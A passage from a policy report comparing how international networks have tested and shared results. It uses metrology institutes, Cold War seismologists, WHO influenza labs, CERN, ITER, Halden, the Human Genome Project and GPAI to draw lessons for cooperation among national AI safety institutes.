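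The secure channel probably does more good than harm, provided that the partners use it only for findings they would otherwise have kept to themselves, since the other members would not have seen those findings anyway. The harm becomes serious if officials start sending ordinary results through it for convenience, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they do.

### Rival groupings

China is not in the International Network, and in July 2026 it founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement creating WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. It had 38 members by mid-August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

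Its guiding idea is "digital sovereignty", meaning that each country should choose its own path in developing digital technology. China set this out in a paper for a United Nations meeting in the same month, along with the aim of "development for all". The idea may appeal to governments that fear being cut off from American models, and the events of June are a good example of that risk. It is less helpful for joint testing, because countries could still compare results but could also use it to argue against any common rule they dislike.

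The United States leads Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI among friendly countries. Japan and the Republic of Korea were among the first to join. Because Pax Silica deals with supply chains, it does not compete directly with the Network's research, but membership may affect whom a country is willing to work with.

Stanciuc reported that in August 2026 the American government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. The choice could be difficult for a small country that wants Chinese help building data centres, American models to run in them, and a place in a network that tests AI in its own languages. If Washington also made countries choose sides in research, the Network would find it harder to recruit members in Africa and Asia, where it has the most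 languages still to cover.

The division also makes the two groups less likely to check each other's results. If they never compare methods, each may publish reassuring tests of its own countries' models, and outsiders would have no common standard for judging them. A person in Nairobi may use an American model at work and a Chinese one at home, and needs to know how both behave. The Network's members can test any freely downloadable Chinese model on their own, but they would learn more if the Chinese developers answered their questions.

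The United States and China also began a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Two governments can discuss subjects that neither would raise in front of forty others, such as what each would do after a serious accident. If the dialogue leads to technical work, Bucknall and colleagues' analysis suggests starting with verification and shared protocols, and leaving joint tests of dangerous abilities until later. The protocols could start from the Network's published guide to testing, because ten governments have already agreed on it and it contains nothing that either side needs to keep secret.

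## Case histories of national laboratories that test and share data together

Rival governments have run joint tests before. During the Cold War, American and Soviet seismologists exchanged earthquake records as members of a group that lasted twenty years. National measurement institutes and influenza laboratories have kept similar networks going for decades. In all three networks, each laboratory kept its own staff and answered to its own government, as the AI institutes do, but followed a common method. All three have also lasted long enough to go through a crisis.

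### The measurement institutes

Most industrial countries have a national measurement institute, which keeps the country's reference standards for quantities such as mass, voltage and temperature. The American one is NIST. Other laboratories check their instruments against these standards, and factories check theirs against the laboratories' instruments.

By the 1980s this system was getting in the way of trade. According to *The CIPM MRA* (Henson, 2015), many American regulators accepted only instruments that NIST had calibrated, even if the manufacturer was abroad. Foreign companies lost time and money, and NIST got more work than it wanted. The larger trading nations made two-country agreements with NIST, but smaller ones did too little trade to get one. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which oversees the metric system for its member governments, noticed the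 trend in 1983. It saw that if every country made such agreements, there would be too many to manage. Covering every pair among 38 countries, for example, would take 703 agreements.

The committee took more than ten years to agree on a better arrangement, and the institutes' directors went through a draft line by line. On 14 October 1999, the directors from 38 countries and two international organisations signed the Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA). The text, CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), is not a treaty and creates no binding obligations. A member can leave at six months' notice.

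In these respects the arrangement is as loose as the International Network, but it commits its members to recognise one another's calibration certificates. An institute has to earn this recognition separately for each measurement, by taking part in comparisons, running a quality system and letting foreign experts review the capabilities it claims.

Countries that were not ready for full membership could join as associates. The smallest economies at first paid as little as a tenth of the lowest full subscription, and since 2011 they have paid at least a fifth. Associates take part through regional organisations. Institutes that have taken part in both a worldwide comparison and a regional one link the two, so a small laboratory can show that its results agree with those of the rest of the world by comparing them with a neighbour's.

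### How a comparison works

The most important tests are called key comparisons. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) describes the usual steps. A committee of specialists appoints one institute as the pilot, which writes a protocol covering what to measure, how to measure it and how to report the uncertainty. The pilot then sends an object, such as a lamp or a microphone, around the participants. Each participant measures it and reports a value with a full account of the uncertainty. Meanwhile, the pilot measures the object repeatedly to check that it hasn't changed.

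The pilot calculates a reference value from the results. The participants review the draft report, and the committee approves it. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), a permanent, government-funded organisation near Paris, then publishes each institute's result in an open database.

If a result looks wrong, the institute gets a chance to find its mistake. The CCL, the committee for length, advises the pilot laboratory to ask for a check before writing the first draft. If a significant deviation remains unexplained, it is recorded in the database, and the institute must either withdraw the affected service or declare a larger uncertainty. This penalty suits a voluntary network because it stops the institute from claiming more accuracy than it has shown, without anyone having to fine or expel it. AI institutes face no similar penalty when their results differ from their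 partners'.

Comparisons also help laboratories find their own errors. In 2013, European institutes compared instruments that measure the electric charge on tiny airborne particles and found that some institutes had understated their uncertainty. The institutes looked for the causes, and in two later worldwide comparisons many institutes were more accurate and gave more realistic estimates of their uncertainty.

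### The normalised error

To decide whether a laboratory agrees with the reference value, the institutes need to know whether the gap is larger than the uncertainties can explain. The usual measure is the normalised error:

*E* = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

*U*₁ and *U*₂ are the uncertainties of the two values, normally at the 95 per cent level. If *E* is between −1 and 1, the values agree.

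Two laboratories can also use the formula to compare their results with each other. Suppose one AI institute finds that a model passes 62 per cent of a set of tasks, give or take 4 points, and another finds 55 per cent, give or take 3. The gap is 7, and the square root of 16 + 9 is 5, so *E* is 7/5 = 1.4. The results disagree, and the institutes should look for a difference in their procedures.

In the Network's pilot test, the American score on school arithmetic was 96.4 per cent and Singapore's first score was 89.9. If both teams used the benchmark's full test set of 1,319 questions, their margins of error were about 1.0 and 1.6 points, and *E* was about 3.4, so the formula would have flagged Singapore's faulty set-up at once. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the American and British scores gives an *E* of about 1.0, right at the limit, but it probably reflected a real difference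 in procedure. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. When two teams use the same questions, their errors are partly shared, so the true uncertainty of the gap is smaller than the formula implies.

A more awkward flaw in the measure is that poor measurements make it easier to pass. If the two institutes in the first example had used a quarter as many tasks, their margins would have been about 8 and 6 points. The same gap of 7 would give 7/10 = 0.7, and they would appear to agree. Frahm and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data*, found this problem in past comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure. Wright, Toman and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer Standard Uncertainty Can Cause Inconclusive Inter-Laboratory Comparisons*, had proposed a third verdict, "inconclusive", for comparisons too imprecise to show anything. When Frahm and Wright applied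 the newer criteria to recent results, most verdicts stayed the same, but some passes became inconclusive. The AI institutes would often need this third verdict, since many of their comparisons between languages use only a single run.

### Ten kilograms

Even the measurement institutes do not always agree. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature instead of a metal cylinder near Paris, so any institute with the right equipment can produce its own. *Realization of the kilogram* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the third comparison of kilograms produced this way, which had ten participants.

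In the second comparison, the Canadian and German results were 50 micrograms apart. The full report, published by the BIPM, gives a combined standard uncertainty of 18 micrograms. Doubling that to reach the 95 per cent level makes *E* about 1.4. In the third comparison, the gap was 28 micrograms and *E* was about 0.8. One of the two weights from China's institute was a clear outlier, 195 micrograms away from the other. The institute checked its work and found no fault. The organisers left the weight out of the calculation with the institute's agreement, but the report still gives the result.

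Because the national experiments have not agreed well enough, the institutes base their calibrations on a "consensus value", an average of the last three comparisons. According to *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026), from the CCM, the committee for mass, following the average would have meant a change of 8 micrograms this year. The committee allowed only 5, so that the world's kilogram would not change abruptly as experiments improved. The institutes thus use an agreed value while they work on their disagreement, which everyone can see.

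### Too much work for a few institutes

The arrangement's main crisis was a heavy workload caused by its success. By 2015 it covered 250 institutes, which had listed almost 24,000 measurement capabilities. A few leading institutes did most of the work of organising comparisons and reviewing claims. Henson, who worked at the BIPM, recalls that their directors had expected a heavy load in the early years but had not expected it to continue. The theory of public goods would predict something like this, because newcomers gained from each comparison while the most capable members supplied much of the staff time.

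The directors asked for a review, which produced CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016). The working group wanted the total effort to stop growing. It recommended that a worldwide comparison in which one object travels from institute to institute normally include no more than three institutes per region. The organisers should consider which institutes were willing to coordinate the regional comparison afterwards. The group also recommended that experienced institutes train newer ones to act as pilots, and that reviewers spend less time on claims where a mistake would do little harm.

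The group also advised institutes not to judge themselves by the number of capabilities they had listed, since some had been splitting their claims. The share of an institute's services that the listed capabilities covered was a better measure.

The institutes had carried out most of the recommendations by the end of 2018, and in 2019 the BIPM opened a new database that helped shorten reviews. In November 2026, BIPM's *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* counted 262 participants and 26,448 capabilities, only about 10 per cent more than in 2015. Institutes have registered about 34 new key comparisons a year since then, compared with about 40 before. The pandemic may account for some of the drop. Delays in reviews have persisted, though, and are on a thermometry group's agenda for 2026.

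There is good evidence that people outside the network use its results. About 49,000 accredited laboratories rely on it to trace their measurements back to a national standard. Henson also repeats an example from the Korean institute. A Korean company built two oil platforms for a site in Russia, with about 10,000 measuring instruments that needed Russian approval. The Russian institute accepted Korean calibrations because both countries belonged to the arrangement, and this saved $16 million. The Korean institute chose the example and has an interest in the figure, but no institute could have produced this kind of saving alone.

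For the AI institutes, the hardest part to copy is the stable test object. A metal weight changes by a few micrograms as it travels between laboratories, and the pilot laboratory can correct for that, but a company can change a chatbot overnight. A model that anyone can download avoids this problem and has one advantage over a metal weight, because every institute can have an identical copy on the same day. However, unlike mass, which doesn't depend on the scale used, a pass rate exists only for a particular set of tasks. If ten institutes agree on a pass rate, they have shown that they can run the same test, but the test may still be a poor guide to how the model behaves.

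The measurement institutes also had customers from the start. Exporters needed certificates that foreign regulators would accept, so their governments had a reason to fund the institutes. So far, no company needs an AI institute's certificate to sell its model abroad.

### Seismologists in the Cold War

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much like an earthquake, and instruments on other continents can record it. Governments considering a ban on nuclear tests therefore wanted to know whether seismologists could detect violations. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and recommended a worldwide network of stations, but nobody built it.

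In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to try again. According to Console's 2025 keynote lecture, *The GSE Story*, the group's first mandate covered stations, data exchange, data centres and their cost. Rival governments could work on these matters without agreeing on whether to ban tests.

Preparing and running technical tests kept the members busy. In the first test, in 1984, they exchanged "Level I" data, a few measurements of each event, such as the signal's arrival time and strength. The Group of Scientific Experts reported that this was the first such test to make regular use of the communications network of the world's weather services. The members therefore did not have to build their own. They also found practical problems that they could not have found by planning alone. They could practice on earthquakes, which happen every day and are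 not secret.

Level I data were easy to send but left out much of the signal. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, seismologists often want the full recording of ground movement, or "Level II" data. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging these too, and the next year the Group of Scientific Experts agreed on a second test using both kinds. The main phase took place in 1991, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. Experts from 32 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, presented national studies to the Group in this period.

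AI institutes must similarly choose whether to send partners a score or the transcripts behind it. Transcripts helped the pilot teams find their own mistakes, but they are also what governments least want to share from tests of dangerous abilities.

For most of its life, the Group had no treaty to work for. American, British and Soviet talks on a test ban broke off in 1980, and the conference in Geneva did not start negotiating one until 1994. The experts carried on, perhaps because they always had another test of their own to prepare and because the work was also useful to seismology. Some stayed for decades. According to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, Svein Mykkeltveit joined as a Norwegian delegate in 1986, helped to plan the Group's third test, and then worked on verification for the treaty's organisation until 2019.

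When the negotiations started, the design was largely ready. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, the negotiators had to take the Group's work into account, and in March 1994 the Group sent them a report on seismic monitoring and its plans for a third test. That test began on 1 January 1995, more than a year before the negotiators finished the treaty. North and Stead, who worked at the test's data centre in the United States, report that the centre collected data from over 200 facilities in five years. The treaty organisation's own centre in Vienna took over on 20 February 2000. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* commits each party to cooperate in sharing seismological data, which had previously been voluntary.

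Ringdal (1996) observed that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four technologies, ahead of those that detect radioactivity, sound in the air and sound in the sea. He gave much of the credit to the Group, in which he had taken part. Seismology would probably have been ahead anyway, because it was an old science with many stations of its own. But the Group had worked out how to move the data between governments, including hostile ones, which seismologists would have had no reason to do alone.

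The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, the treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

Seismologists can study an explosion from thousands of kilometres away without asking the country that caused it. A model in a company's data centre gives off no such signal, so an AI network cannot detect a dangerous one remotely, and testers need the company's consent or a law that compels access. The Group's example is more useful for showing what rivals can do before they agree on any rules. American and Chinese institutes could run the same tests on a freely available model and exchange the results, as the seismologists did with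 earthquakes. They would then have a working method if their governments ever wanted a treaty.

### Influenza laboratories and the Indonesian dispute

In 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) founded a network of national laboratories to track changes in influenza viruses so that vaccines could be kept up to date. The laboratories collect samples from patients, identify the viruses and send a selection to a few larger centres, which compare them in detail. Twice a year WHO's experts recommend which viruses the next season's vaccines should contain. Manufacturers then need about six months to produce the vaccine, so a laboratory that sends its samples late has largely wasted its effort. Few research networks have such a strict timetable or such an obvious use for their results.

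Countries sent virus samples by custom. Fidler (2008) explains in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that no treaty required them to, and that companies got the viruses free.

At the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By 16 February 2007 it had recorded 81 human cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to the American Society of International Law. Indonesia complained that it gave its viruses away but could not afford the vaccines companies made from them. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO acknowledged that others had applied for patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them.

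In February 2007 Indonesia signed an agreement with the American company Baxter to trade H5N1 samples for help with making vaccines. eFeedLink's *Indonesia to resume sharing bird flu samples if rules change* (2007) reported that Indonesia would resume sending samples to WHO only if WHO stopped passing them to commercial vaccine makers. David Heymann of WHO replied that Indonesia was putting its own people at risk as well as everyone else, because vaccines would not match the Indonesian strains. WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* reported that China had also gone almost a year without sending specimens.

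It was unclear whether international law required Indonesia to share its virus samples. New health regulations, which came into force in June 2007, required countries to give WHO "public health information". The United States argued that this included virus samples, but the term can also be read to mean only facts, which would exclude physical samples. Indonesia relied on the principle, from the treaty on biological diversity, that a country controls the biological resources in its territory. Fidler thought this a poor fit, because that treaty protects plants and animals that countries want to conserve, and everybody wanted to get rid of H5N1. But he found it plausible that Indonesia had no legal duty to share when the dispute began.

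The standoff continued even after the United States and Japan offered $18 million in March 2007 to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines. Indonesia resumed sending samples in May, when WHO's members passed a resolution in favour of a fairer system, but stopped again in August. A meeting in November produced no agreement, although Indonesian officials wrote afterwards that participants had at least acknowledged a "breakdown of trust", according to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*. Indonesia sent more samples in February 2008.

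WHO's members finally agreed on new terms in May 2011, in the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, but not seasonal ones, and relies on two standard contracts. Under the first, laboratories in the network agree not to seek patents on the viruses they exchange, and to credit and involve the scientists who supplied them. The second is between WHO and any company that wants the viruses. Vaccine makers must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to WHO, reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay half its running costs, and their combined share came to $28 million a year.

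Indonesia did not get everything it wanted. WHO distributes the vaccines and money according to need, so a country does not receive more for sending more samples, and can benefit without sending any. The most valuable promises are also untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. A company may now be able to design a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence without ever receiving a sample. Still, the network survived and has about 150 national laboratories today. In 2025 WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement based on a similar exchange, but left the detailed terms for later negotiation.

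Indonesia could bargain because it had something physical that nobody else could supply. Kenya could not do the same with its work on the AI tests, because other members could hire Swahili speakers. In AI, the scarce things are unreleased models, which private companies own. The United States is therefore the country most like Indonesia, since most of these models come from there and its government cut off foreign users in June 2026. But Indonesia wanted vaccines that only richer countries could make, and it is less clear what the United States needs from the other nine members. They might offer native speakers for its tests, or early reports of attacks on their banks and hospitals.

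## Case histories of research programmes and facilities paid for jointly

Measurement institutes and influenza laboratories pay for their own work and share the results. In other fields, governments have gone further and shared a budget, a machine or one very large task. The five programmes below did this in different ways.

| Programme | Legal form | How members pay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
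| CERN (particle physics, from 1954) | Treaty organisation | Cash, in proportion to national income | A council in which each state has one vote |
| ITER (fusion energy, from 2007) | Treaty organisation | Mostly parts of the machine, in fixed shares | A council that must be unanimous on the largest questions |
| Halden Reactor Project (nuclear safety, from 1958) | Joint project under the OECD, renewed every three years | Contributions to each programme, about a third of them from the host country | A board of the organisations that pay |
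| Human Genome Project (1990 to 2003) | Consortium without a treaty | Each funder pays its own laboratories | Funders and heads of laboratories, by agreement |
| Global Partnership on AI (from 2020) | Voluntary partnership without a treaty | A few host governments pay for expert centres | A council of members, within the OECD since 2024 |

### CERN's fixed shares

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because none of them alone could keep up with American accelerators. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Members help it with scientific information, but they may withhold anything they think would harm their security if revealed.

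Every three years CERN's Council calculates each member's share of the budget from its average net national income. *Managing the Laboratory and Large Projects* (Lebrun and Taylor, 2017) describes a formula that keeps any one state's share below 25 per cent. In 2026 the 25 members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. CERN lists Germany's part as 252 million and Estonia's as 2 million, and each has one vote. National income only roughly measures what physics is worth to a country, but it is much harder for a country to understate its income than the benefits it receives, on which Olson wanted to base each member's share.

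The members also made it hard to abandon a project halfway. The Council can set a minimum period for which a state must stay in a programme and a limit on spending during that period. It can later change either only if no participating state votes against it, so the others cannot raise the limit over one government's objection. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. Each year the Council adopts a budget for the next year, firm estimates for the two years after that and provisional ones for two more, so that the laboratory can plan ahead.

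Within these limits, the governments mostly leave CERN alone. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former director-general, told the American Physical Society that the Council never tended to micromanage.

### Two disputes that nearly stopped CERN

In 1964 CERN's designers published plans for an accelerator about ten times as powerful as their existing one, to be built in a second laboratory elsewhere in Europe. Britain withdrew from the project in 1968 (Europhysics News, 1976). By the end of 1969 six states were willing to pay for it, and five of them wanted it on their own territory.

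Adams (1971), in *The European 300 GeV Programme*, explained why European governments could not decide whether to build a second laboratory for a 300 GeV accelerator. Their science budgets had grown by around 15 per cent a year in the mid-1960s, but growth had since slowed to a few per cent. A second laboratory would have meant scaling down the first. The Americans were well ahead with a similar machine, and choosing among five suitable sites was politically awkward.

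Adams, who directed the project, and a small group at CERN then proposed putting the new accelerator next to the old one, which would feed particles into it. This halved the cost and brought the first experiments forward from the eighth year to the sixth. It also ended the argument over sites, because the saving was possible only next to the old accelerator. In February 1971 ten of the twelve members joined the project, including Britain.

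The other dispute was about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which physicists used to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The Council approved it in December 1994. To win approval, France and Switzerland had agreed to pay extra as hosts, according to Europhysics News (1995), and members' ordinary contributions would not rise with inflation for three years. In August 1996 Germany announced that it had to pay less anyway, and threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms.

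Germany had only one of 19 votes, but it and Britain, which also wanted cuts, supplied more than a third of the budget. Llewellyn Smith said that "outvoting them wouldn't lead to a stable solution". Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997) describes the compromise. The Council cut every member's contributions by 7.5 to 9.3 per cent from the levels planned in 1994. To build the collider anyway, it spread the payments over more years, allowed bank loans, cut salaries and closed two other projects. The United States, which was not a member, tentatively promised $530 million, and Japan and several other countries also contributed.

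The LHC started in 2009, four years later than CERN's Council had planned in 1996. By then CERN had reduced its permanent staff by about 800 to pay for it, according to Canelli (2026) in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*. She compares it with the Superconducting Super Collider, an even larger American machine that Congress cancelled in 1993 after construction had begun. In her view, the difference was that the Europeans were willing to finish their project.

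CERN's rules probably also helped. A European government that wanted to save money had to bargain with 18 others, whereas Congress could drop the American collider from its budget. But the LHC was also much cheaper, partly because it reused an existing tunnel, so one comparison cannot show how much the rules mattered.

The members will soon face the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a strategy that calls for a 91-kilometre successor to the LHC, but it has not agreed on how to pay for the machine. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion, which is roughly twelve years of all the members' present contributions.

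### ITER and the price of dividing a machine

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union (through Euratom), India, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, and it came into force in October 2007.

CERN collects money and buys most of its equipment from whichever companies make the best offer. ITER's members mostly contribute in kind. Each has a "domestic agency", which orders parts of the reactor, usually from companies at home, and delivers them to the site, where the ITER Organization assembles them. The EU covers about 45 per cent of the cost and the others about 9 per cent each. Contributing in kind appeals to governments because they can spend most of their contribution at home while their own industries learn to build a fusion reactor.

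The members must agree unanimously to set the total budget, change the cost shares, choose a director-general or alter the main management structure. On most other questions they try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, with votes weighted by contribution.

The project has become much later and more expensive. In 2005 American officials expected their country's part to cost $1.1 billion and to be finished in 2013. By 2014 their estimate was $3.9 billion and 2032, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*. The dates for the whole machine moved too:

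| Schedule set in | First operation | First use of deuterium and tritium, the real fusion fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2019 | Later than 2019 |
| 2016 | 2025, as a brief test | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034, with a more complete machine | 2039 |

Newspapers described ITER's 2024 schedule change as a delay of almost ten years. ITER (2024) replied, in effect, that the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value and that the most important experiments will be three or four years late. That is a reasonable defence of the newest schedule, but it leaves out the delays before 2016.

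Nobody has a reliable figure for ITER's total cost. Because the members pay by supplying components, they count contributions in a virtual currency, and each works out for itself what its components cost in real money. In 2024 Gizmodo repeated a figure of more than $22 billion, about four times the first estimates. A 2014 American review put the United States' 9.1 per cent share at up to $6.5 billion. At that upper figure, the whole reactor would cost over $70 billion if the other members' costs were in proportion. In 2024 the director-general asked for another €5 billion for the central organisation alone, according to ITER's *Press conference*.

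Outside reviewers put much of the blame on how the members had organised the project. In 2013, management reviewers led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that ITER "is in a malaise and could drift out of control". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that the reviewers found the leadership weak and wanted far fewer senior managers. They also complained that the central staff did not see the domestic agencies' success as necessary for their own, and told the council to start acting like a board of directors. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, but little had changed.

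National claims to posts made this worse. Japan had won the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the site to Europe. The second director-general, also Japanese, said he could not always appoint the best people to key posts regardless of nationality. The council's chairman disagreed, saying the director-general could have done so but had not always resisted the political pressure.

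The reviewers also found causes that better management could not have removed. An American government review noted that the design was only 55 per cent complete and that permits from the French nuclear authorities would be harder to get than planners had assumed. IFPiLM's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* reports that the same reviewers doubted whether the central staff had enough expertise to integrate parts from so many countries. The council approved reforms in response to every recommendation of the Madia review, appointed a new director-general and brought the domestic agencies into the project's management. The schedule then slipped again, partly because of the pandemic, so either the reforms came too late or the organisation had been only part of the problem.

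### Why shared parts worked for the LHC's detectors

A machine made of essential parts is a weakest-link good, because it cannot be finished until the last part arrives. If each of seven members has an 80 per cent chance of delivering on time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do so is 21 per cent. ITER has far more than seven essential parts, so its chance would be even lower under the same assumptions.

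In-kind contributions sometimes work well, however. CERN supplied only about 20 per cent of the value of the LHC's detectors, which record the collisions. Universities and institutes in many countries provided the rest under memoranda of understanding, which bound them only to do their best. More than 100 institutions might work on one detector. This arrangement was formally looser than ITER's treaty, yet Lebrun and Taylor, who spent much of their careers at CERN, report that it worked remarkably well.

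They credit both the physicists' strong wish for a working experiment and CERN's central role. CERN's staff handled technical coordination and finances, and outside committees checked progress regularly and demanded action when a part was late. When the collaborations tried to fully hand over the design and supply of the detectors' magnets, all four large experiments had problems, and CERN had to take back closer control. Even "free" equipment costs the project something, because somebody has to coordinate its delivery and make it fit.

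They would still prefer to build a large accelerator with pooled money. The host laboratory would buy parts worldwide by competitive tender and eventually give each country a fair share of the contracts. They were CERN veterans recommending CERN's own method, but the record of the two organisations supports them.

The AI institutes also contribute in kind, with translations, test tasks and staff time. Their joint tests are less vulnerable to delays than ITER, because a test in nine languages is still useful if the tenth translation arrives late. But the institutes have no equivalent of CERN's technical coordinators, whose whole job is to make other people's contributions fit together, so the institute leading a joint test has to do that work as well as its own.

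### Halden's three-year programmes

The Halden Reactor Project was much smaller than CERN or ITER and closer to the AI institutes' work, because its subject was safety. From 1958 nuclear regulators, laboratories and companies paid for research at a small reactor inside a mountain in southern Norway. Researchers tested how fuel and reactor materials stand up to long use and sudden changes, and later how control-room operators behave under stress. *Halden Reactor Project*, published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, describes it as the agency's oldest joint project. By 2018 organisations in 19 countries were paying for it.

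The sponsors of the Halden Reactor Project agreed on the work and the money for three years at a time. *The Halden Reactor Project*, published by IFE, the institute that ran the reactor, puts Norway's share as host at about 35 per cent, though other accounts give 30 per cent. Over 60 years, the sponsors decided about 20 times whether to renew. A regulator or fuel company that had learned nothing useful could leave at the next renewal, so the researchers had good reason to study what their sponsors needed. The sponsors also kept some results for members, which gave others a reason to join and pay.

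It is hard to say how much these rules helped the project last. Few test reactors like Halden's existed, so the sponsors might have stayed under other terms. A drawback of short programmes is that nobody can promise a young researcher ten years' work on a three-year budget.

Regular renewal kept the research going but did not prevent the reactor's closure. The sponsors shared the cost of the research programme, while the Norwegian institute, a self-owned foundation, carried the financial risk of the building and everything in it. The institute lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years and needed emergency money from the state in 2018, NEI Magazine reported. The reactor had leaked in 2016, and a faulty valve had kept it shut since March 2018. On 27 June the institute's board decided, against the votes of the employees' representatives, to close it for good. Bellona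 (2018), an environmental group that had questioned the reactor's safety for three decades, called the decision a major victory.

Most of the network survived the closure of its reactor. The network's first regular large meeting afterwards drew 170 people from 19 countries, according to IFE. The research on people and control rooms, which had never needed the reactor, became a separate project in 2021. The fuel and materials programme was due to finish in 2023, but OECD NEA lists an extension until December 2026 to complete it.

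Halden's sponsors shared the cost of the research but not the reactor's losses, though they could have shared both. The International Network similarly depends on its coordinator, Britain, which pays to keep it running. The other members would find out how much that costs only if Britain stopped paying.

### The Human Genome Project's daily data

The governments and charities behind the Human Genome Project divided the task of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA among laboratories in six countries. Each funder paid its own laboratories, with no shared budget or machine. The danger was that the laboratories' results would never be combined. According to the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, successful biomedical scientists at the time kept their data to themselves for as long as they could.

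In February 1996 the leading scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed on three rules, which yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?* lists:

- All the human DNA sequence that the project produced would go into the public domain.
- Laboratories would release each sequence within 24 hours of completing it.
- They would announce in advance which parts of the genome they intended to read.

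The rules were practical as well as idealistic. Daily release let other laboratories spot mistakes early, and the announcements kept two teams from unknowingly reading the same stretch of DNA. The biologists John Sulston and Robert Waterston had already tried sharing data daily while studying the DNA of a small worm, so they could tell the others that it worked.

Their example was probably not enough without pressure from funders. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about 90 per cent of the sequencing, so laboratories that wanted to stay in the project had to accept their terms. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own policies on access to data. The NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, says it had previously allowed its grantees six months to release data, but in April 1997 it required the large laboratories it funded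 to release assembled sequences within 24 hours.

Releasing data openly also helped a competitor. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would finish the genome sooner than the public project and sell access to its database. Celera could use everything the public laboratories released, but they could not see its data. The public project sped up, and the two sides announced their first drafts together in June 2000.

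The 24-hour rule also soon needed revision. It applied to assembled sequences, but laboratories had begun to use a method that left assembly until near the end of a project, so they could have followed the rule and still withheld their data for a long time.

The AI institutes could adopt two of the three rules without giving up much. Each institute could announce which models and dangers it planned to test, and could publish non-sensitive results by a fixed deadline. The Paris Declaration did not set one. The institutes would find a deadline harder to enforce than the genome project did, because no single funder pays for most of their work. Unlike the genome laboratories, they could not release everything.

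### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments had tried to share research on AI before the institutes existed. Canada and France led the founding of the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020. Its experts worked on projects on topics such as responsible AI, data and the future of work. Canada and France, and later Japan, hosted and paid for centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo that supported the experts, and the OECD supplied a secretariat.

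The Global Partnership on AI had trouble with its structure, mission and budget, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). When a few hosts pay for most of the work, the other members have little control over it and little reason to defend it. In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI, and together they had 44 member countries (OECD, 2024).

GPAI's members argued that the merger would reduce cost and duplication and put all the countries on an equal footing (OECD, *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat*, 2024). According to the OECD's merger proposal, they agreed to it in principle in June 2024, but only after asking for clearer terms on what the expert centres would do. Four years after GPAI's launch, its members were still negotiating the role of the centres that supported most of its research.

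These judgements concern the organisation, not the quality of its experts' reports or whether any government or company acted on them. Like the early partnership, the International Network has no common budget and relies on a few members for most of the work. Its narrower subject, measuring AI systems, is an advantage because it makes the network's purpose clear to members.

### What a "CERN for AI" would do

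Several people have proposed an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, but for different purposes. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an early supporter, links the idea in *A CERN for AI and the global governance* to a neutral international agency that would look for technical and political ways to make AI safe. The petition *Securing Our Digital Future* (openPetition, 2023) asked the EU and four governments for a shared facility for open-source AI and research on its safety. It collected 3,627 signatures but did not succeed.

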